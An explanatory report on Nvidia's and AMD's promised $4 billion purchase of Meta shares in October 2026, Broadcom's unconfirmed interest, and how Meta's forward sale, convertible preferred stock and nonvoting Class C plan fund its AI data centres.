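# AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom's Purchase of Meta Shares and Their AI Chip Deals with Meta (October 2026)

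## What did AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom announce in October 2026?

In late October 2026, Meta began selling new shares to pay for AI data centres. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supply chips for those data centres, had told Meta that they might buy up to $5 billion of the stock between them. Nvidia then said it would invest $3 billion and AMD said it would invest $1 billion. Both announced their investments together with news about Meta's use of their hardware. Broadcom appears to have made no public statement about a purchase.

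These statements were separate, and some were much firmer than others, but press reports soon combined them into a single $5 billion deal.

### The four companies

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and it already relies heavily on AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see. In September 2026 it also launched Muse, a personal agent that handles email, books trips and operates web pages for its users. (Meta uses the same name for the family of AI models behind it.) These uses of AI require a lot of computing power. *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试* (孙, 2026) reported that Meta was building four computing clusters of more than one gigawatt each and planned to nearly double its total capacity within the year. Meta designs some of its AI chips itself, under the name MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), and buys others from several makers. In February Meta (2026)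 called this a "portfolio approach" and said it made the company's infrastructure more resilient and flexible.

Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips. It sells Meta processors for training and running AI models, general-purpose processors, and the network equipment that connects them. The two companies announced a multi-year partnership in February 2026, under which Meta would deploy millions of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin processors, according to the business news site Verdict.

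AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) competes with Nvidia in AI processors and with Intel in general-purpose processors. Meta has deployed millions of AMD's EPYC server processors over several generations. Dina (2026) reported in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta* that Meta also uses AMD's Instinct AI processors for training and for the systems that rank and recommend posts.

Broadcom makes networking chips and also develops custom AI processors with large customers that want their own designs. It has worked with Meta on one of these, MTIA, so it can gain when Meta builds its own chips instead of buying them from Nvidia or AMD.

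### GPUs, CPUs, racks and gigawatts

A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor found in every server. It runs ordinary programs and handles long, varied sequences of instructions well. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but running an AI model consists largely of multiplying very large tables of numbers, which can be split into small calculations and done simultaneously. GPUs therefore do most of the computing in training, when a model's internal numbers are adjusted to fit data, and in inference, when the finished model answers requests.

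Agents have made the CPU more important again. An agent booking a flight uses GPUs to produce text, and CPUs to open web pages, run code, fetch data and track its progress. 台灣產經新聞網's *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來* (2026), a Chinese-language AMD press text, makes this case. AMD has an interest in the argument because it sells both kinds of chip, but the division of labour it describes is not controversial.

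The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so many GPUs have to work on them together and constantly exchange results. GPUs are expensive, and they sit idle while they wait for data. Suppliers therefore now sell rack-scale systems, which are cabinets of GPUs, CPUs and network parts designed to work as one machine. AMD's version, Helios, has 72 GPUs per rack. Nvidia's closest equivalent has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026).

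Companies often state the biggest orders for such equipment in gigawatts, or billions of watts, of power the hardware will draw. In February 2026, AMD announced a multi-year agreement with Meta for up to 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs and expected shipments for the first gigawatt to begin in the second half of the year. The unit suits a buyer that has to find power for every machine it installs, and an agreement that covers several generations of chips, because nobody can yet say how many of a future chip Meta will need.

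Readers can't work out the number of chips or their price from a gigawatt figure alone. For illustration, suppose a rack of 72 GPUs needed 200 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. One gigawatt would then power 5,000 racks, or 360,000 GPUs. If the next generation needed 400 kilowatts a rack, the same gigawatt would power half as many GPUs, though each would presumably be faster. The agreement is also for "up to" 6 gigawatts, so Meta could end up with less.

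### From Meta's results to the closing date

The sequence began on Wednesday 21 October, when Meta (2026) reported that its third-quarter revenue had risen 26% in a year while its operating income had fallen 37%. Riley (2026) reported in *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares* that the company also announced a new class of nonvoting shares that day, Class C, which would help it raise capital.

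Meta launched the share sale on Monday 26 October, before the New York stock market opened. Reuters' *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026) put the total at about $35 billion. According to Meta's launch announcement, this consisted of $22.5 billion of Class A common stock, its ordinary listed shares, and an offering of preferred stock that must later convert into common stock. Meta also planned to sell up to $60 billion of the new Class C shares from 2027, and many headlines added this to the $35 billion to give a total of $95 billion. The chipmakers were interested only in the Class A shares.

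Meta disclosed that interest in a filing the same day. At 5:45 p.m. New York time, MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026) still described all three companies only as having "expressed interest."

Nvidia's announcement is also dated 26 October, although some accounts put it on the 27th, probably because of time zones. The news seems to have come out on the evening of the 26th in California, when it was already the 27th in Europe and Asia. EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026) was citing a Reuters report of Nvidia's $3 billion by 6:37 a.m. UTC on the 27th, which was 11:37 p.m. on the 26th in California.

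Meta priced the shares that same evening and announced the pricing at 10:01 p.m. California time (Meta, 2026). By then it had increased the common stock portion to $25 billion, which brought the immediate sale to about $37.5 billion and the whole plan to $97.5 billion. When reports give different totals for Meta's fundraising, it is often because some use the figures from before this increase and others use the figures from after it.

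AMD followed on Tuesday 27 October with a release headed "AMD and Meta Advance Strategic Partnership". Besides announcing the $1 billion share purchase, AMD said Meta had installed the first Helios systems and was testing them. AMD expected a broader deployment "in the near future".

Meta expected the common stock offering to close on Thursday 29 October, subject to conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026).

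### How firm were the promises?

The first and weakest statement was in Meta's filing. According to EconoTimes' account of it, the three chipmakers had given Meta indications of interest, which were not binding, for at most $5 billion of Class A stock between them. An indication of interest is a big investor's answer when banks selling a large block of shares ask in advance how much it might want. It helps the banks judge demand but commits no one. Meta did not assign an amount to any of the three companies and warned that each might buy a different amount or nothing. On the morning of 26 October, nobody outside the companies and their banks could say how much stock, if any, Nvidia would buy.

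Nvidia went a good deal further. "NVIDIA will invest $3 billion in Meta's equity offering", wrote NVIDIA (2026), with no "up to" and no "may". The same release is much looser about some of the hardware. Meta "intends" to expand its use of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform and Vera CPUs. It "will" deploy Nvidia's Spectrum-X network equipment and its BlueField-4 chips, which take over networking, storage and security tasks. The two companies will only "consider" working together on OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running AI agents in isolation, and on Sentry, a tool for monitoring what agents do. Nvidia put no quantity, value or delivery date on the hardware plans it described, so the $3 billion is the most exact promise in the announcement. (The February partnership had at least spoken of millions of GPUs.)

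Nvidia announced its investment in Meta together with the hardware business, but its release did not say that Meta had to buy chips in return for the money, or that the investment depended on an order. The release links the two with the phrase "In addition", while the headline of Reuters' *Nvidia, Meta Deepen AI Ties With $3 Billion Investment Deal* (2026) presents them together as a "deal". The companies' interests may still be connected without any such condition.

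AMD was equally definite about the money, saying it "will invest" $1 billion, according to Dina's report of the release. Its hardware news was firmer than Nvidia's, because the February agreement had already set a ceiling of 6 gigawatts and Meta had machines on its premises. AMD said Meta had installed the first Helios systems and was testing them. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, described Helios as "now running at Meta", which could be misread as meaning that it was already serving Muse users.

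AMD and Nvidia's combined $4 billion investment can reasonably be treated as firmly promised, although "will invest" may not have been a binding commitment. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta*, wrote that AMD "commits" the money, while Kanchwala, in *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta*, wrote that the two chipmakers had "confirmed plans". Kanchwala's wording is safer because a press release is not a purchase contract, and Meta could not necessarily have enforced one against either company. But both were listed companies naming exact sums for an offering due to close within days, so backing out would have been embarrassing and possibly a legal problem with their own shareholders. AMD also made its announcement after Meta had set the price, by which time the banks in such a sale have normally begun telling investors how many shares they will get. Proof that the shares changed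 hands would have to come from a later source, such as the companies' accounts.

### Broadcom and the $5 billion figure

Broadcom appears to have made no comparable public promise to buy Meta shares, and no public statement that it had bought any. Its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a financing deal for another customer, the AI company Anthropic, and does not involve Meta's share sale, though the two could be confused because Broadcom published it on 26 October, the day of Meta's launch. Under the deal, a newly formed company will borrow money, buy Broadcom's AI processors and network equipment, and lease them to Anthropic.

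The $1 billion that reports attribute to Broadcom comes from subtraction. Deutscher reasoned that the three companies together planned to invest $5 billion and that Nvidia and AMD accounted for $4 billion, which "suggests" that Broadcom would buy the remaining $1 billion. This is a sensible guess, and the round number makes it more plausible. But it treats $5 billion as a fixed total, and Meta had given that figure as the upper end of a nonbinding range. Meta's disclosure would still have been accurate if Broadcom had bought $300 million of stock, or none. Nvidia or AMD could also have settled on a different amount from the one it first mentioned, and then the remainder would not show how much Broadcom planned to buy.

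Some headlines left out the uncertainty. ServerNews' *NVIDIA, AMD и Broadcom купят акции Meta✴ на $5 млрд* (2026) says in its headline that all three companies will buy $5 billion of Meta shares, but the article itself gives $4 billion for Nvidia and AMD and describes Broadcom only as interested. The evidence made public in October supports the article. The three companies indicated that they might buy up to $5 billion of Meta stock, and only Nvidia and AMD then promised to buy, for a total of $4 billion.

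## Why did Meta need to sell shares?

Meta could pay its bills in October 2026, but it was spending more on data centres than its business produced in cash, and its managers expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars more over the following years.

### Profit and cash in the third quarter

Meta took in $64.60 billion in the third quarter, $63.06 billion of it from advertising, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Operating income fell from $20.54 billion a year earlier to $12.99 billion, mostly because of a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. Without that charge, operating income would have been about $22.88 billion, or 35% of revenue, compared with 40% a year earlier. Excluding the settlement, Meta's costs rose by about 36%, while its revenue rose by 26%.

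Free cash flow, which is cash from operations less capital expenditure, fell from $10.63 billion to minus $2.12 billion. A company can report a large profit and still run short of cash because accountants spread the cost of a long-lived asset over its useful life. If a data centre costs $10 billion and should last ten years, it reduces profit by about $1 billion a year, but the company has to pay the full $10 billion during construction.

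The figures in the table come from Meta's results, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) and *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The first figure for cash from operations is the sum of the two below it.

| Billions of dollars | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 30.0 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

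Over the year, cash from operations grew by less than $3 billion and capital expenditure by more than $15 billion. The settlement probably had little to do with the negative figure, because most of the charge reduced profit well before any cash left the company. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta will pay about $12.7 billion of the settlement in annual instalments over ten years.

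Meta was also planning to spend faster. In October 2025 it expected capital expenditure of $70 billion to $72 billion for that year, Newsday reported. With its first-quarter results in the spring, it forecast $125 billion to $145 billion for 2026 (Meta, 2026), and by October it had raised the lower end to $135 billion. Even if Meta had spent as much in the first quarter as in the second, the October forecast would leave at least $38 billion for the fourth.

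But the 2026 gap was small for Meta, which could have covered it from savings. Its operations produced $96.87 billion in the first nine months, and another quarter like the third would bring the year's total to about $130 billion, $5 billion to $15 billion less than the capital expenditure forecast. Meta had $90.3 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, according to a summary of its second-quarter earnings call by the brokerage Longport. The 2026 shortfall therefore doesn't explain a share sale of $37.5 billion.

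### The bills still to come

Meta needed the money mostly for payments due in later years. Rijo found $454.52 billion of non-cancelable commitments in Meta's quarterly report, most of them for AI infrastructure. Meta is contracted to make these payments even if its plans change. They are spread over a number of years, but they equal about three and a half years of Meta's cash from operations at the current rate.

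In May, Meta's managers showed the board forecasts that the company would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as autumn 2026. Rijo (2026) reports this in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, citing the information statement that Meta filed on 21 October about its new share class. In that filing, a committee of directors wrote that Meta "presently has sufficient capital resources for its current needs", but the directors wanted to raise money before the company ran short.

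The committee also wanted Meta to raise money soon, "before competitors saturate various funding options". Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had been raising large sums for AI or were about to. Even very large investors limit how much they put into one industry, so a company that comes late may have to sell its shares for less or pay more interest on its bonds.

Court cases could take some of the same cash. On the day Meta published its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay a $25 billion civil penalty in a privacy case. Interest on the judgment is 15% a year, which Rijo calculates as about $3.75 billion. Meta intends to appeal and warned that it might have to post a bond or other collateral while it does so. The settlement with the states could cost a total of up to $18.59 billion. None of the coverage of the share sale shows that Meta raised the money for these purposes, but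 a company facing such claims has less freedom to spend its reserves on data centres.

### What the money buys

This capital expenditure pays for land, buildings, electrical and cooling equipment, processors and network parts, including those for Meta's four gigawatt-scale clusters. Meta also rents computing from outside cloud companies, and that rent is not part of its capital expenditure. In January, when Meta first forecast its 2026 expenses, it expected most of the growth to come from infrastructure, including this rent and the depreciation of equipment it already owns.

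Some of this capacity serves the advertising business. Muse, Meta's personal agent, is a newer and less predictable source of demand. It gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks, according to 华尔街见闻's *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*. That figure counts everyone who has tried Muse, so regular use is lower. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that about 25% of the people who had set it up used it every day. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal figures from a few weeks after the launch showing that more than 3 million people sent Muse at least one request a week and more than 4 million used it in some way.

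Zuckerberg's comments on the same call suggest that a shortage of computing power is holding back a worldwide launch. According to Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026), he said that Muse would need a great deal of computing in the near term and that Meta was building capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. An agent is expensive to run because one errand can involve many steps, and at each step the model has to read a page or a message and decide what to do. To reduce the cost, Meta planned to make Muse's use of computing ten times more efficient within a year, as 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026) reported.

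Even then, Meta would need far more machines. A billion users is 100 times as many as Muse had in October. If each used it as much as the first 10 million did, and Meta reached its tenfold goal, Muse would still need ten times its present computing power. This is only a rough estimate, since later users may use Muse less than the first ones did, and agents may take on longer tasks.

### Cash, bonds, joint ventures or shares

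Meta had four main ways to pay. The simplest was cash from operations, which had covered all of its capital expenditure until the third quarter. Meta could also move money between projects, and said it would shift some investment to AI from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality and smart glasses business. 杨 reported that Meta expected Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. The $3 billion to $4 billion saved would pay for about ten days of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate.

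The second way was to borrow. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and its long-term debt had reached $83.66 billion by 30 June 2026, according to Meta (2026). Debt is usually cheaper than equity because lenders accept a lower return in exchange for being paid before shareholders, and because interest reduces the tax bill. Longport reported that Meta's management, discussing the second quarter, gave lower cost as a reason for relying more on debt and said it preferred long-term borrowing for long-term investments such as AI infrastructure.

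But Meta has to pay interest and repay its bonds whether or not its AI products make money. If it borrowed another $300 billion, its long-term debt would rise to more than $380 billion, about three times its annual cash from operations. Lenders would probably want higher interest well before that point.

Meta's third way to fund data centres was through joint ventures. In October 2025 it put its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana into a venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, which took 80%. The partners expected to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and on long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connections. The venture owns the site and Meta rents it, so most of the construction cost stays out of Meta's capital expenditure and debt. Meta still owes rent and must also pay for the processors, which the $27 billion does not cover. Longport's summary also mentions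 a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas.

Meta's fourth source of money was new shares. Meta does not have to repay people who buy its common stock or pay them interest, and if its AI products disappoint, the buyers share the loss. But existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company after the sale. The October sale reduced their stake only modestly. Meta sold $25 billion of Class A stock, or 40 million shares at $625 each, which is about 1.6% of the roughly 2.6 billion shares implied by its net income and earnings per share. Still, Meta had reportedly not sold new stock to the public since 2013. *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) called the whole plan, including the later sale of nonvoting shares, the largest equity raise in the company's history.

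Meta has not published a direct comparison of these choices for the October sale. It said only that the preferred stock was for "general corporate purposes". Meta most likely sold shares because it needed more money than any one source could provide. Adding equity also makes it easier for Meta to borrow later, because lenders have a larger cushion against losses.

### Why the new shares have no votes

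Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg holds most of the Class B shares, which gives him about 61% of the votes with 13% of the company (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). His percentage of the votes falls slightly whenever Meta sells Class A shares to others.

Mark Zuckerberg told the directors' committee that he would not support a significant equity financing that reduced his voting power. After eight months and 33 meetings, he and the committee agreed on the nonvoting Class C stock. In Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), the board said the company could use this stock to raise capital, pay employees and buy other companies without diluting existing votes. Shareholders will receive one free Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they own. The board hopes this will create an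 active market from the start, so that Class C trades close to the price of Class A.

Meta's managers wanted to be able to use the new shares by the end of 2026, but those shares will not exist until 19 January 2027. A sale in October therefore had to use the existing type of common stock, and Nvidia and AMD said they would buy into an offering of voting shares. Selling 40 million Class A shares would reduce Zuckerberg's voting power only slightly, from about 60.6% to 60.2%.

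Meta could have raised about $700 billion in equity before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). That weakens the case that Meta needed to sell nonvoting stock rather than ordinary shares to fund its data centres. The obstacle was Zuckerberg's refusal to give up part of his margin, though Meta also uses stock for pay and acquisitions, which would have reduced his percentage further.

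California's Proposition 40, a proposed wealth tax on billionaires, gave Zuckerberg another reason to want the change. Voters were due to decide on it in November. Gioino put Zuckerberg's potential bill at $12 billion and said that, before Class C, paying it would have meant selling the shares that give him control. With Class C he could sell stock and keep his votes. Zuckerberg had also told directors that he might leave the state. *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta’s board to stay in California* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the deal ties the benefit to his staying for eight years. The Founder Alignment Agreement limits how he can sell his Class C shares, except for a first portion that he may sell freely. He can receive more such share dividends later only if Meta's stock reaches what the board called "extraordinary" price targets.

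Other shareholders had no vote on the plan. Holding companies linked to Zuckerberg had 56.1% of the votes, enough to approve it alone by written consent on 20 October. Some shareholders then sued to block it. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) quotes them as saying, "Zuckerberg has always been fixated with his control". The board responds that a committee of independent directors negotiated the terms and unanimously recommended them. The suit concerns the $60 billion of shares that Meta hopes to sell from 2027. Meta could complete the sale to Nvidia and AMD whatever the court decides about Class C.

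### Does the spending pay?

Meta argues first that AI helps its advertising business. It says AI keeps people on its apps for longer by recommending posts they want to see, and makes each advertisement worth more by matching it to people more accurately. In the third quarter, Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each on average, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Together, those increases account for almost all of the 26% growth in advertising revenue. Daily users grew by only 3%, so most of the extra advertisements went to people who were already using the apps.

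These results fit Meta's argument, but they don't prove it. Meta could also show more ads by placing them closer together, and ad prices rise when advertisers have more to spend. Rijo found that online commerce was the largest source of the growth, so strong demand from online shops may explain part of it. To separate these causes, outsiders would need the results of Meta's own experiments, in which some users get the new AI systems and others don't.

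Revenue also rose by 26% in the third quarter of 2025. The analyst Debra Aho Williamson told Newsday at the time that such growth made it "clear" that Meta's use of AI in advertising was working. A year later, capital expenditure was 80% higher, but revenue was growing no faster. Maintaining that rate on a larger base is still an achievement, and it would be unfair to expect the many new data centres that are not yet running to have raised revenue already.

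Investors have changed their minds about Meta's spending more than once. Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reported that Meta's shares plunged in October 2025 after Zuckerberg warned of higher spending to come and told analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting". The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reported that the shares rose by as much as 7% after the October 2026 results. Before those results, Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would turn into returns for shareholders.

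There is even less evidence of how much Muse will earn. Meta plans to keep it free for most people, charge heavy users, and take a fee from businesses when it helps them complete a sale. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, reported that Zuckerberg expects it to earn more per user than Meta's apps do. According to Сизов, Zuckerberg said the apps earn a few hundred dollars per user a year. That figure must refer to rich markets such as the United States, because Meta's worldwide revenue is only about $70 a year for each daily user.

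Early shoppers have spent an average of more than $200 per purchase. Meta's fee is not public, but if it kept 5%, it would earn $10 on a $200 purchase. A user would have to make 30 such purchases a year for Meta to earn $300, and Meta would have to pay for the computing out of that.

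## How does the share sale work, and what did the chipmakers buy?

Nvidia and AMD promised $4 billion, which would buy 6.4 million Class A shares at $625 each, about a quarter of 1% of Meta. The money did not go straight to Meta, whose contracts with two banks let it wait until November 2027 to issue new shares and collect the cash.

### The three parts of the plan

Meta launched two offerings on 26 October and announced a third for 2027. The table gives the amounts at launch and after Meta priced the common stock that evening.

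| Billions of dollars | At launch | After pricing | When Meta gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A common stock | 22.5 | 25.0 | By 19 November 2027 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | 12.5 | 12.5 | When the sale closes |
| Class C at-the-market programme | up to 60 | up to 60 | Gradually, from early 2027 |
| Total | up to 95 | up to 97.5 | |

The two totals differ only by the extra $2.5 billion of common stock. Both include the $60 billion programme, for which Meta has no buyers yet.

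Neither total includes the extra shares that the underwriters, the banks handling the sale, could buy. Meta expected to give them 30 days to buy up to 37.5 million more depositary shares, the units in which it sold the preferred stock. These would be worth $1.875 billion, or 15% of that offering. Underwriters often sell more shares than the basic offering contains. They then cover the difference by using the option if the price rises, or by buying shares for less in the market if it falls.

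The common stock came with a similar option. Deutscher (2026), in *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock*, described it as covering "3.375 billion additional shares", which must be an error because Meta has only about 2.6 billion shares in total. The figure was almost certainly in dollars, since 15% of $22.5 billion is exactly $3.375 billion. If the option grew in line with the offering, it would cover $3.75 billion of stock, or 6 million shares. With both options used in full, the October sale would total about $43 billion.

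### How the forward sale works

In an ordinary share sale, a company issues new shares, investors pay for them, and the company has the money within days. Meta used a forward sale agreement for its common stock, which separates the sale to investors from the issue of new shares. EconoTimes named the two forward purchasers, the banks on the other side of the contract, as Morgan Stanley Capital Services and Goldman Sachs. The transaction has four steps:

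1. The forward purchasers or their affiliates borrow 40 million existing Class A shares. The lenders in such deals are usually large funds that hold shares for years and lend them out for a fee.
2. The underwriters take the borrowed shares and sell them to investors at $625 each, for a total of $25 billion. The forward purchasers get the money, less the underwriters' fee. Meta gets nothing at this point.
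3. On one or more dates up to 19 November 2027, Meta issues 40 million new shares and delivers them to the forward purchasers. They pay Meta about $24.9 billion, before its expenses.
4. The forward purchasers give shares back to the lenders, which closes the loan.

The difference between $25 billion and $24.9 billion, about $2.50 a share, is probably the underwriters' fee. That would be a small fee for a share sale, at around 0.4% of the money raised.

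Meta has in effect fixed its selling price more than a year ahead. If its shares have fallen to $500 when it delivers them, the banks still pay roughly $622.50 each, so Meta receives $24.9 billion for stock worth $20 billion. If the shares have risen to $800, Meta must deliver $32 billion of stock for the same $24.9 billion. The price at delivery matters little to the banks in either case, because they have already sold the borrowed shares and owe the lenders shares rather than money.

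The final payment could differ somewhat from $24.9 billion. In forward contracts of this kind, the price usually rises a little each day to reflect short-term interest rates, since the banks have the use of the money until they pay. The price is usually reduced for dividends and sometimes for the cost of borrowing the shares. If these adjustments added a net 3% over a year, for example, Meta would receive about $750 million more.

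Meta needs hundreds of billions of dollars, but it probably put off collecting this $25 billion because it didn't need the money yet. It had about $82 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, according to EconoTimes, and its largest data centre bills fall in later years. A forward sale let Meta take advantage of October's demand for its shares without increasing its share count before it needed the money. Meta gives up the chance to sell at a higher price later, but avoids the risk of having to sell after the price falls.

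The sale will not reduce existing shareholders' percentage of Meta until the company issues the 40 million new shares, because the shares that investors bought in October already existed. The drop in Mark Zuckerberg's voting power, from about 60.6% to 60.2%, should therefore also come at delivery, which could be as late as November 2027.

### The convertible preferred stock

Meta gets cash from the $12.5 billion of preferred stock as soon as the sale closes, because the stock has no forward contract attached. Buyers receive a fixed dividend until 15 August 2029, when their shares must convert into common stock. They have to take Meta common shares whatever those are worth, whereas the owner of an ordinary convertible bond can ask for the money back if the share price has fallen.

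Meta sold the stock as 250 million depositary shares, each representing one-twentieth of a preferred share. The $12.5 billion total works out to $50 per depositary share, or $1,000 per preferred share. The smaller units are easier to trade, and Deutscher reported that they would have their own ticker symbol on Nasdaq.

The number of common shares a holder gets depends on the share price near the conversion date. A mandatory convertible normally has a lower and an upper reference price. Below the lower price, the holder gets a fixed maximum number of shares and loses money as the share price falls. Between the two, the number of shares shrinks as the share price rises, so the holder gets stock worth the original $1,000. Above the upper price, the holder gets a fixed minimum number of shares and gains as the share price rises.

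The example below uses invented terms, only to show how the conversion works. It assumes a 6% dividend, a lower price of $625 and an upper price 25% higher, at $781.25. Each preferred share would then convert into at most 1.6 common shares ($1,000 divided by $625) and at least 1.28 ($1,000 divided by $781.25). Dividends of $60 a year would total about $168 by August 2029. The last column shows what $1,000 of common stock bought at $625 would be worth, excluding its own dividends.

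| Meta's share price in August 2029 | Common shares received | Their value | Value plus preferred dividends | $1,000 of common stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.60 | $800 | $968 | $800 |
| $700 | 1.43 | $1,000 | $1,168 | $1,120 |
| $900 | 1.28 | $1,152 | $1,320 | $1,440 |

The preferred stock does better than common stock at the low and middle prices because of its dividend. At $900 it does worse, because the holder has given up the first 25% of the rise. It suits investors who want income and can accept a smaller gain. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has issued similar stock with a 6.25% dividend. The London Company, an investment manager, bought some for an income fund, according to Insider Monkey's *Alphabet (GOOGL)*. Alphabet's rate is a useful guide to what buyers were accepting in 2026, but Meta's may differ.

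In this example, Meta would pay $750 million a year in dividends and issue between 16 million and 20 million common shares in 2029. If it had instead sold $12.5 billion of common stock at $625 a share, it would have issued 20 million shares immediately. With the preferred stock, Meta therefore pays more cash in the first years but may issue fewer shares in the end. It also never has to repay the $12.5 billion, whereas it would have to repay a bond.

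### Selling Class C shares from 2027

The at-the-market programme for Class C shares is the largest part of the plan and the least certain. EconoTimes, citing Meta's 26 October filing, reported that Meta had not yet signed an agreement with any bank and that the terms and timing were undecided.

In an at-the-market programme, a bank sells small batches of new shares on the stock exchange during ordinary trading, at the market price. The company can sell faster when the price is high and stop when it is low. Meta would not need to gather orders for one large sale, but it can't know in advance how much it will raise. If it spread $60 billion evenly over a year of about 250 trading days, it would sell about $240 million of stock a day.

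When Meta gives shareholders Class C shares in January 2027, the number of shares will double without making the company worth more, so the price of a Class A share should fall by roughly half. Someone with one $625 share would then have a Class A share and a Class C share worth about $312 each, assuming investors pay little extra for a Class A share's vote.

At $312.50 a share, Meta would have to sell 192 million Class C shares to raise $60 billion. That is about 3.7% of the company, more than twice the 1.6% in the October sale of common stock.

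A fall in the Class A price from $625 to around $312 in January would not be a loss for Nvidia and AMD if they still owned the stock, because they would also have an equal number of Class C shares. Forward contracts and convertible stock normally contain terms that adjust for such a change.

### What Nvidia and AMD bought

According to Meta's filing, the chipmakers had indicated interest in the Class A common stock. Nvidia and AMD each promised money for Meta's "equity offering", a broader phrase that could also cover the preferred stock.

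Nvidia and AMD almost certainly paid $625 a share, because underwriters in a public offering sell to all buyers at one price. Neither company announced a discount or a seat on Meta's board.

Neither Nvidia nor AMD appears to have announced a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period. Investors who buy shares in a US public offering can normally resell them at any time, but US rules usually make buyers in a private sale of new shares wait at least six months before selling on the open market. Unless they privately agreed to limits on selling, Nvidia and AMD could have sold their Meta shares within days. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence of a long-term commitment than their announcements about "partnership" might suggest.

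Meta expected the sale to close on 29 October. It very probably did, because the underwriters had already priced the shares and had far more orders than they could fill, and the failure of a $25 billion sale would have been major news. But neither Nvidia nor AMD appears to have confirmed receiving its shares. The stakes are also far below 5% of a class of shares, the level at which US rules require an investor to file a public report.

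The next good evidence should come in February 2027. Large investors in the United States must report their holdings of US-listed shares every quarter, and Nvidia has done so since 2024. Its filing for 31 December is due in mid-February and should include any Meta shares it held on that date. AMD normally publishes its annual report in the same month.

In the forward sale, Nvidia's $3 billion and AMD's $1 billion went to the forward purchasers, along with the other buyers' payments. Unless Meta chooses to deliver the new shares sooner, it may not receive the money until November 2027, and so could not use it to pay for the Helios racks or Nvidia processors arriving in late 2026. The sale still helped Meta plan, because with $24.9 billion under contract it could afford to spend more of the cash it already had.

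### The size of the stakes

An investor's ownership of Meta is its fraction of about 2.6 billion shares, but its voting power has to be calculated separately because each Class B share carries ten votes. Meta disclosed that holding companies linked to Zuckerberg owned 315,826,951 Class B shares on 20 October, which gave them about 56.1% of the votes. Those shares carry about 3.16 billion votes, so all of Meta's shares carry about 5.63 billion.

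| Buyer | Amount | Shares at $625 | Part of all Meta stock | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3 billion | 4.8 million | 0.18% | 0.085% |
| AMD | $1 billion | 1.6 million | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| All three, if they bought the maximum | $5 billion | 8 million | 0.3% | 0.14% |

Neither Nvidia nor AMD can influence Meta with so few votes, so any influence the chipmakers have comes from the hardware they supply. Zuckerberg has about 3.4 billion votes, some 700 times as many as Nvidia would have, and would win an ordinary shareholder vote even if every other shareholder opposed him.

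The stakes are also too small for Meta's share price to matter much to the chipmakers. If Meta's shares fell by half, Nvidia would lose $1.5 billion and AMD $500 million. Both could lose much more if Meta bought fewer chips.

### Demand for the shares and the price since

Investors asked for about five times as many common shares as Meta was offering, according to a Bloomberg report that cited people familiar with the sale (reported in Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). For a $25 billion offering, that implies orders of about $125 billion.

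That number probably overstates how much investors wanted to spend. Big investors know that banks will cut their orders in a popular sale, so they often ask for more than they want. Still, demand was strong enough for Meta to sell an extra $2.5 billion of stock. The chipmakers' $4 billion was 16% of the shares sold but only about 3% of the orders, so it is hard to argue that Meta needed their money to complete the sale.

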